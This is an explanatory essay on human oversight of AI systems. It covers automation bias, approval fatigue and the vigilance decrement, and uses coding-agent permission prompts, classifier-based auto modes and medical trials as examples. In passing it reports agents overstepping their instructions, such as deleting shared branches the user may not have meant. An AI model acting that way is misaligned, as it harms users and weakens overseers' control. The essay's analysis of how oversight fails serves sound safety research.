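# Automation bias, fatigue and slow reaction in human oversight of AI, and whether asking people fewer, selected questions helps

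## What does overseeing an AI system ask of a person?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person follows what the system does and can step in when it goes wrong. This overseer, whose job is to notice and stop the system's errors, may be a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan, a safety driver in an automated car, or a programmer whose software agent is rewriting files. An overseer who judges outputs or requests one at a time is usually called a reviewer. Some of the demand for overseers comes from law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

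Psychologists and engineers were studying people who supervise machines, in cockpits and nuclear plants, long before AI agents existed. Overseers repeatedly fail in three ways: they accept wrong outputs, they tire and stop looking, and they act too late. One proposed remedy is to ask less of them. In a query-based design, the system acts alone by default and sends a person a limited number of queries, each asking about one selected decision. Whether this helps depends on what the overseer's job involves.

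### Three ways to arrange the work

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of incidents, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. Branches are parallel lines of work in a software project. Some exist only on the programmer's own machine, others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

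The programmer could have watched the agent's commands on screen continuously, free to interrupt at any moment, while the agent ran without waiting for approval. The agent could instead have stopped before every action to ask for permission. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to this. According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Or the agent could have stopped only at selected actions, which might or might not have included the deletion.

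A permission prompt is a query, since it puts one decision to a person and waits for the answer. A query-based design differs from blanket approval in how many questions it sends and how it picks them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what the agent can touch, and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. OpenAI instead had a second model review them. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore faced three questions instead of 720, but the second model decided the remaining 717, so the user's safety now depends largely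 on that model's judgement.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. A second model, the classifier, screens actions for risk and blocks or allows them. The person gets a prompt mainly when a rule they wrote requires one, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. How much an agent may do alone is therefore a setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the general point that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it grow with the agent's capability.

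In practice people mix the arrangements and drift between them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Users seem to move from approving actions towards watching the agent, although the figures don't measure how closely they watch. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants described setting limits in advance, monitoring the run and reviewing the finished work. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. Reviewing finished work can help repair some damage, but it comes too late to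 stop an agent from deleting a colleague's branch.

### See, recognise, respond

To save the branches, the programmer has to see the delete command, recognise that it reaches the shared server, and cancel it before it runs. Gaube and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They say monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment.

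Seeing what an AI system did is harder than it sounds. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Although nothing in the log was hidden, hardly anyone would read it for one answer. Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its result fell within the permitted tolerance, so someone who checked only the output would have accepted it. The researchers went through the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly as a stand-in for the group.

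A person can also look straight at an error and not recognise it. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) reports an experiment in which people searched images for armed individuals with the help of a detection program. It separately counted the targets that searchers never looked at and those they looked at but judged harmless. A better display might prevent the first kind of miss, but it would do little for a programmer who reads the delete command and does not know which branches it covers.

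Oversight also requires a person to respond. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is of no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. A person may also see the need to intervene but lack the power to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

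*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet. They are causal power (the person can change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation and the remedies), self-control (the person can decide on a course and carry it out) and fitting intentions (the person wants to reduce the risk). Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the condition fails because of the job.

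Sterz and colleagues suggest that preselecting outputs may aid epistemic access, since the person has fewer cases to understand. Query-based designs are built on this hope, but they also assume that the system will hand over the unusual cases, an assumption the EDPS warns against. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its builders gave it no way to defer, that is, to hand the decision to a person. These frameworks are useful as checklists, but designers need measurements to know how much is lost when a condition is only half met.

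### Catch rate, false alarms and base rate

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests from a coding agent, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. The base rate of harm is 2%. The reviewer refuses 12 of the 20 harmful requests, so the catch rate, which is the share of errors shown to a person that the person recognises, is 60%. The reviewer also refuses 49 of the 980 sound requests, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

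Only 12 of the 61 refusals, about one in five, were justified, even with such a low false-alarm rate. Harmful requests are rare, so a small share of the sound requests outnumbers a large share of the harmful ones. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests, since one who approved everything without reading would be right 98% of the time and catch none.

Catch rate by itself can mislead in the other direction, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) observes that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion, and it proposes the standard remedy from signal detection theory, a measure of sensitivity:

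d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is about 1.9. A colleague who caught 90% of the harmful requests and refused 27% of the sound ones would have the same d′. The two would be equally good at telling harmful requests from sound ones, but the colleague would refuse more readily and raise about 260 false alarms, compared with the first reviewer's 49.

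Harmful requests are probably rare. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing model refused seven of 720 requests, about 1%, though its decisions don't prove which requests were harmful or safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. It may be, but if 1% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99% of them.

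Anthropic measured catch rate directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic had a product to promote, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. People might also take somewhat more care in real work, because the testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

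### Multiplying the steps

A person stops a harmful action only if it reaches them, they recognise it, and their response arrives in time. Write r for the chance that the action reaches a person, c for the chance that the person then recognises it, and t for the chance that the response to a recognised error comes in time. The chance of stopping the action is

r × c × t

The factor c is the catch rate. A command that scrolls past while the programmer is looking elsewhere has still reached the programmer, so the miss lowers c but not r. A person with no power to intervene has a t of zero, however quickly they react.

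The figures in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the factors trade against one another.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | r | c | t | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Approving every action | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 15% |
| Queries, good selection | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Queries, poor selection | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% |

Continuous watching shows the person every action, but they pay little attention to each, and half their responses come too late. Requiring approval for every action removes the delay problem, because the agent waits for an answer. If the system instead asks the person only about selected actions, 40% of the harmful ones never reach anyone, but this still stops four times as many as watching does. On these figures, selected questions work better than watching if the system asks about more than 15%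 of the harmful actions, and better than blanket approval if it asks about more than 30%.

The results depend mostly on two of the assumptions. One is that people recognise half of the errors when they see few questions, against 15% when they see everything. If c stayed at 0.15, good selection would stop only 9% of harmful actions, barely more than watching and fewer than blanket approval. The other is that t equals 1, which requires a safe default, meaning that whatever the system does while it waits causes little harm. Sitting idle is usually a safe default for a coding agent, but it isn't an option for a car at motorway speed.

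Each factor is conditional on the step before, so the factors can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. But c must be estimated from the harmful actions that reach the person. Reviewers will catch a high share of these if the system passes on only glaring cases, so a catch rate from another setting may be badly wrong.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the US food-assistance programme, also separates how many errors the AI flags from how many of those reviewers correct. In its base case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so together they correct 64% of the detectable errors. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 80%. The AI cannot detect some types of error, and only ordinary review of unflagged cases can find them.

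Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, lowers c. So does fatigue, whether from answering many permission requests (approval fatigue) or from watching a long time for rare signals (vigilance decrement). Slow reaction lowers t. A query-based design is meant to raise c and t, but it lowers r, and the reviewer cannot make up for that by being more careful. In Anthropic's published tests, an early version of the auto-mode classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If everything it flagged had gone to a person, r for those actions would have been about 0.83, though this is a rough figure because there were so few cases.

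## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI outputs?

Most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse a plainly dangerous command, although it was on their screens and the agent was waiting for their answer. This is usually called automation bias, but the term covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Some reviewers never look at the output. Some notice a problem but defer to the system anyway. Others have decided, not unreasonably, that looking isn't worth their time.

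### From the cockpit to a theory

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulator, staged an engine fire, and had an automated checklist recommend shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although their instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, so only the difference can be attributed to the automated one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes this study and traces the theories that grew out of it.

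By 1998, Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had defined automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These include commission errors, such as shutting down the wrong engine on the system's advice, and omission errors, such as letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. In their 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

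Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people accept wrong outputs because they spend as little mental effort as they can, and an automated cue lets them stop early. If so, it should matter little whether they think the computer is wiser than they are, and the correlation between that belief and commission errors was indeed weak. In an earlier experiment of theirs, however, faith in computers strongly predicted compliance. They suggested that whether people find hard-to-get evidence depends on how diligent they are, but the earlier participants had all the relevant information within easy reach, so their beliefs about the computer mattered more.

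Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review explained the bias mainly through trust and attention. People who trust a system too much give less attention to evidence that could contradict it, whether or not they realise it. The review also listed conditions that make the bias worse, including when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, much as a coding agent's permission prompt does, and when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case. Earlier researchers had blamed divided attention, as when a pilot flies, navigates and talks at once. Being busy does make the problem worse, but Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found the same errors in people doing a single task, such as reading electrocardiograms.

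### Not looking, and deferring after looking

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, a programmer who approves an AI agent's command to delete old branches without reading it shows the weak form. A programmer who reads the command, suspects that it affects the shared server, and approves it because the agent is usually right shows the strong form.

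An experiment by Lyell and colleagues, also from 2017, illustrates the weak form. They had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system with decision support. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

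Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as "readily accessible" if a person with the right expertise could recognise it with reasonable effort, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This restriction is sensible, and it weakens companies' complaints about careless users. If a developer faces hundreds of permission prompts a day, some of the clicking that looks like bias is due to the company arranging the work badly.

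The strong form, in which people drop their own view for the system's, is more controversial, because a sceptic can say that they have simply noticed the system is better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's record supports, however unsure of themselves the users feel. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy and knows that the scoring system has little data on such applicants, but still defers to its high-risk label. This definition works, but one bad outcome cannot show that trust was excessive, because even well-placed trust sometimes ends badly. To show bias, an experimenter needs many cases in which people would have done better by deferring less.

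Klingbeil and colleagues came closer to isolating the phenomenon in 2024, with a game in which players saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had already looked at the evidence and formed a view, so a failure to look at the evidence cannot explain the change.

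### Measuring a changed mind

The most direct way to measure a commission error takes three steps. A person judges a case alone, then sees the system's advice, then judges again. If the first judgement was right, the advice wrong and the final judgement wrong, the advice very probably caused the error. The rate to report is

reversals ÷ cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice wrong

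Suppose a reviewer sees 50 cases and the advice is wrong in ten. The reviewer first judges eight of those ten correctly, but then switches to the wrong answer in two of the eight. The reversal rate is 25%. Dividing the two reversals by all 50 cases would give 4%, which sounds harmless. Published figures also use different denominators. The 7% that Jovchevski and colleagues quote from a pathology experiment is 38 harmful reversals divided by all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the advice was good.

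Asking for a first judgement also changes what is being measured, because it makes people look at the case when many would ordinarily have gone straight to the advice. Most experimenters therefore compare results under wrong advice with results under right advice. But this comparison doesn't separate any harm from being misled from the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

In the best-known medical example, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3%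 and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The study didn't test a deployed product, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so these numbers don't predict what happens in a clinic.

They may also overstate the harm done by bad advice itself, since this comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. In a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

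*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether language models have the same effect on doctors who know the models' weaknesses. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

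Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the mixed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the mixed set. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If those cases contributed nothing to the gap, the loss on the sabotaged cases averaged about 28 points. This is a large effect, given that the physicians had learned to distrust the tool and were free to ignore it.

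### When skipping the check pays

Perhaps many of these people made a reasonable bet. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, H the loss if the error slips through, and k the cost of the check. A check pays only if

e × d × H > k

Suppose a system errs 1% of the time, an error takes 100 minutes to repair, and a two-minute check finds 80% of errors. The check saves an expected 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so a reviewer who skips it is behaving sensibly. Checking becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes 2.5% or the repair time passes 250 minutes.

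This reading predicts several research findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI output becomes harder to verify, which a rising k should cause. The reading also explains why reviewers who know the system can err, and who may have its error rate about right, still accept wrong outputs.

Skipping a check can be sensible for the reviewer but bad for everyone else. Suppose an error wastes 1,000 minutes, of which only 100 are the reviewer's and the rest are colleagues'. The check prevents an average loss of eight minutes for the group, but only 0.8 minutes for the person who has to do it. Institutions can make checking even less worthwhile for the reviewer by punishing disagreement with the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers, many of them doubtful about risk-assessment tools, preferred to use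 them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also describe physicians who may get an "overprescriber" flag if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system for scoring patients' risk of drug misuse. The people in these examples may follow the software without trusting it too much.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate, e, to judge whether checking is worthwhile. If an update raises e from 1% to 5%, a check now saves four minutes on average, which is more than it takes. But a person who has stopped checking has no way to notice the change until an error causes a problem.

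Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people accept more errors when rejecting a value takes more effort. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was right. The researchers had written the values themselves. Some participants could reject a value with a click, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type rejected fewer values and missed more errors.

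They also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others. In signal detection terms, the extra typing made people less ready to refuse, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling good values from bad. Four of the seven scored values in this experiment were wrong. Where errors are rare, the same shift would make overall accuracy look even better, although people would still miss a larger share of the errors than they would without the extra typing.

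The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Beck and colleagues found that participants caught 82% of values with garbled digits and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. If the error rate and loss in the inequality stay the same, a check for garbled digits is worth 0.82 minutes and a check for broken rules is worth 0.31. Reviewers who lack the knowledge to find an error have little reason to look for it, and more diligence would not help them much. Calling their missed errors automation bias hides a shortage of expertise.

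### What the cost of checking cannot explain

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether the effort of checking fully explains why reviewers accept wrong outputs, by making checking almost effortless. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers received a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The study randomised which version each teacher saw and whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI system.

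Teachers who saw the harsh mark under a colleague's name gave marks that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark. When the harsh mark was labelled as an AI's, this gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

The label had a modest effect, 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Teachers missed the fair mark by 1.4 points even when no machine was involved, and by more when the existing mark was lenient, so most of the error came from following the existing mark. The effort of checking doesn't easily explain the label's effect, because checking took the same effort under both labels. Teachers also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's on average, which should have led them to check its marks more.

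Goulas and colleagues suggest that people see a strict marker as competent when it is a machine, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability in their statistical analysis. This explanation is best treated as a guess, because it fits poorly with the low average ratings and the teachers gave those ratings after they had marked the work. The label's effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but nothing here suggests that familiarity with technology makes people better reviewers.

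Other results support this. The players in Klingbeil's game had already done the work of forming a view when the AI label influenced them. The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, and reading mammograms was the task. Ten correct suggestions in a row were also weak grounds for trust. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from a short record, ten successes and no failures still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next suggestion is wrong.

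Noticing that a command is plainly dangerous might take only three seconds, or 0.05 minutes. With an error rate of one in a thousand and the other figures as before, the expected gain is 0.08 minutes, so a glance is still worthwhile. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to lose, which lowers H and may excuse some of them for not checking. A developer with production data at stake has less of an excuse. The time a check takes seems to explain much of the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look, but it explains the strong form poorly.

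### Good advice turned down

People also reject advice they should have taken. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although two readings of the same scan can easily share a mistake.

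Similarly, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm err avoided it even when it outperformed humans.

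*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants were both too trusting and too dismissive of the AI. They put in less effort when it was confident, yet they responded too little to its predictions, mostly because they overrated their own judgement.

Another, simpler explanation is that a reviewer may accept most recommendations whatever their quality. A reviewer who follows four in five this way will accept 80% of the wrong ones and reject 20% of the right ones. Urging this reviewer to be more suspicious will reduce acceptance of both. That helps if accepting a wrong recommendation is the worse mistake, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling good advice from bad. The attitudes that Beck and colleagues measured a week before their experiment had partly this effect. Participants who were sceptical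 of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. They were more accurate on balance, though the test favoured them because more than half the scored values were wrong.

### Which remedies help?

Giving reviewers an AI's reasons, so that they can spot bad ones, doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased answers wiped out much of the gain, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar problem in 2002, when explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they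 had.

An explanation can help if it makes the check easier or more likely to succeed. A paragraph of fluent reasoning often does neither, because the reviewer has to check the reasoning too. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, which is about as useful as an explanation can be, and they still ended up well short of the fair mark.

A general warning that the system can be wrong applies equally to its good and bad outputs, so it doesn't help reviewers decide which ones to reject. A warning about a specific output can help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case,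 an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A case-by-case light could help people decide which outputs to check, which is also the purpose of a query. If a red light means that 30% of such outputs are wrong, a two-minute check is worth 24 minutes by the earlier calculation. If a green light means that 0.2% are wrong, the same check is worth about ten seconds. But the trial tested both cues together, so the benefit may not all come from the lights. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural mistakes, which the models may share. If a physician accepts a wrong answer because its light is green, that is still automation bias, but toward the light instead of the AI that gave the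 answer.

The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice. Because every participant was trained, the trial shows that the training was not enough, but not that it was useless. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou draws a similar lesson from the Greek experiment. She says people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail, and to build habits of pushing back. She and her colleagues are developing a course based on this, but it is not yet known whether it works.

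Cognitive forcing changes the order of work, for example by making people commit to a judgement before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a practical problem for companies that sell such tools.

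Having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice should help mainly against the weak form of the bias, because they can't give a judgement without some look at the case. It should help less against the strong form. Klingbeil's players and the pathologists had already formed a view when they received the advice, and some in both groups changed their minds for the worse. Jovchevski and colleagues would therefore also use tools that prompt users to reflect on a recommendation before they adopt it.

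Cognitive forcing takes time. If a first judgement on each permission request took two minutes, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use would take 24 hours, while the three questions that reached the user would take six minutes. Cognitive forcing is therefore realistic only where people face few decisions, and any benefit depends on how well those decisions are chosen.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether an output is wrong and another repair it, so that reviewers don't make extra work for themselves by finding an error. A coding tool could do something similar by having the agent propose a safer alternative whenever the user refuses a command.

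### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of how easily people trust a system's output too much or without thinking. This duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the And postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies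 time to write the technical standards that will explain how to comply.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find several faults with Article 14. It requires awareness of automation bias when it could have required a reduction in it, and providers may conclude that a notice in the manual is enough. The experiments support this concern, since physicians with 20 hours of instruction still showed the bias, though they were presumably more aware of it than any notice would make them.

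Article 14 also places the duty to address automation bias only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation that deploys the system controls workload, staffing and training. A separate article requires deployers to assign competent and trained overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier think that requirement could plausibly be read to include a duty about automation bias, though the text doesn't state one.

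Enforcement would be hard in any case, because one wrong decision rarely proves bias and sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, which misses the target, but picking one more woman would have met it. An overseer who accepts the result may be biased towards the machine or may have judged the result fair.

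They also note that the Act doesn't address algorithm aversion, so a provider might comply by making reviewers suspicious of everything. They mainly propose that the coming standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The most rigorous version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, which they expect legislators to find too expensive. That may be true for hospitals and courts, but the cost looks less prohibitive for software, since a company can plant a bad command in a session, as Anthropic did.

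*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concludes that they rely on oversight that, according to most research, people cannot provide reliably. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a low-ranking official instead of the vendor or the agency.

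The experiments support the claim that reviewers don't reliably catch wrong AI outputs, though they do catch some. Very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, and most of Beck's participants caught the simpler errors. Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that case.

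## How do fatigue and stress change what reviewers catch?

A reviewer who catches most errors in a twenty-minute test may catch far fewer at the end of a long shift. People usually blame fatigue, a word that covers three different problems. The vigilance decrement comes from watching for rare signals. Approval fatigue comes from answering many requests, and clinicians call it alert fatigue when the requests are warnings and reminders from medical software. General tiredness comes from lost sleep or a long day, and people carry it from one task to the next.

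These declines affect different ways of arranging the work. A query alerts the person who has to answer it, so that person doesn't have to keep watch. The vigilance decrement is therefore mainly a problem for a programmer who watches an agent's commands scroll past, and approval fatigue for a programmer who answers its prompts. Tiredness can affect both programmers.

### Watching for rare signals

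During the Second World War, British airmen searching radar screens for German submarines on long patrols missed more signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes how Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. His subjects watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour session, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments with many other tasks, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

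A 10% loss is small compared with the effect that a wrong suggestion had on radiologists, but some conditions make the loss larger. People detect fewer signals when events come quickly. They also detect fewer when events come at irregular intervals, because they then have no safe moment to rest. A programmer who follows a coding agent's log is likely to face both conditions.

A falling catch rate can have different causes. Suppose an observer begins a watch with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. This gives a d′, which measures the ability to tell signals from everything else, of about 2.5. An hour later the catch rate is 70%. If false alarms have dropped to 2.5%, d′ hasn't changed, and the observer has only become more reluctant to report a signal. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 2.2, which suggests that the observer has lost some ability. But an observer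 who kept the original skill and stopped looking for an eighth of the time would also catch 70%, with false alarms of 4.4% and a d′ of about 2.2, so these measures barely distinguish lost ability from lapses in attention.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why observers detect fewer signals over time. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they become less sensitive to them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, casts doubt on the loss of sensitivity, partly because observers in many experiments raise few false alarms and partly because they may stop attending to the display for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent studies in which reluctance and lapses of attention were the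 only robust predictors of the decline. If that is right, it is mildly good news for oversight, because a reviewer whose attention has lapsed can still recognise an error, and a question that requires an answer may bring their attention back.

Hancock has questioned whether the decrement matters outside the laboratory, arguing that experimenters create it by forcing people to keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people who monitor surveillance and military displays also detect fewer critical events as time passes. However, they report that people who read mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time, which they attribute to the high stakes. Another possible reason is that a mammogram reader has to judge every image, which is more like answering queries than watching a clock.

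### Exhausted or bored?

Psychologists' two main explanations for the vigilance decrement seem to contradict each other. According to overload theories, watching uses up a limited supply of attention that only rest restores. In support of this, harder tasks often produce a steeper decline, and sleep loss makes it worse. People also find these tasks tiring and stressful, which early theories based on boredom could not explain, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

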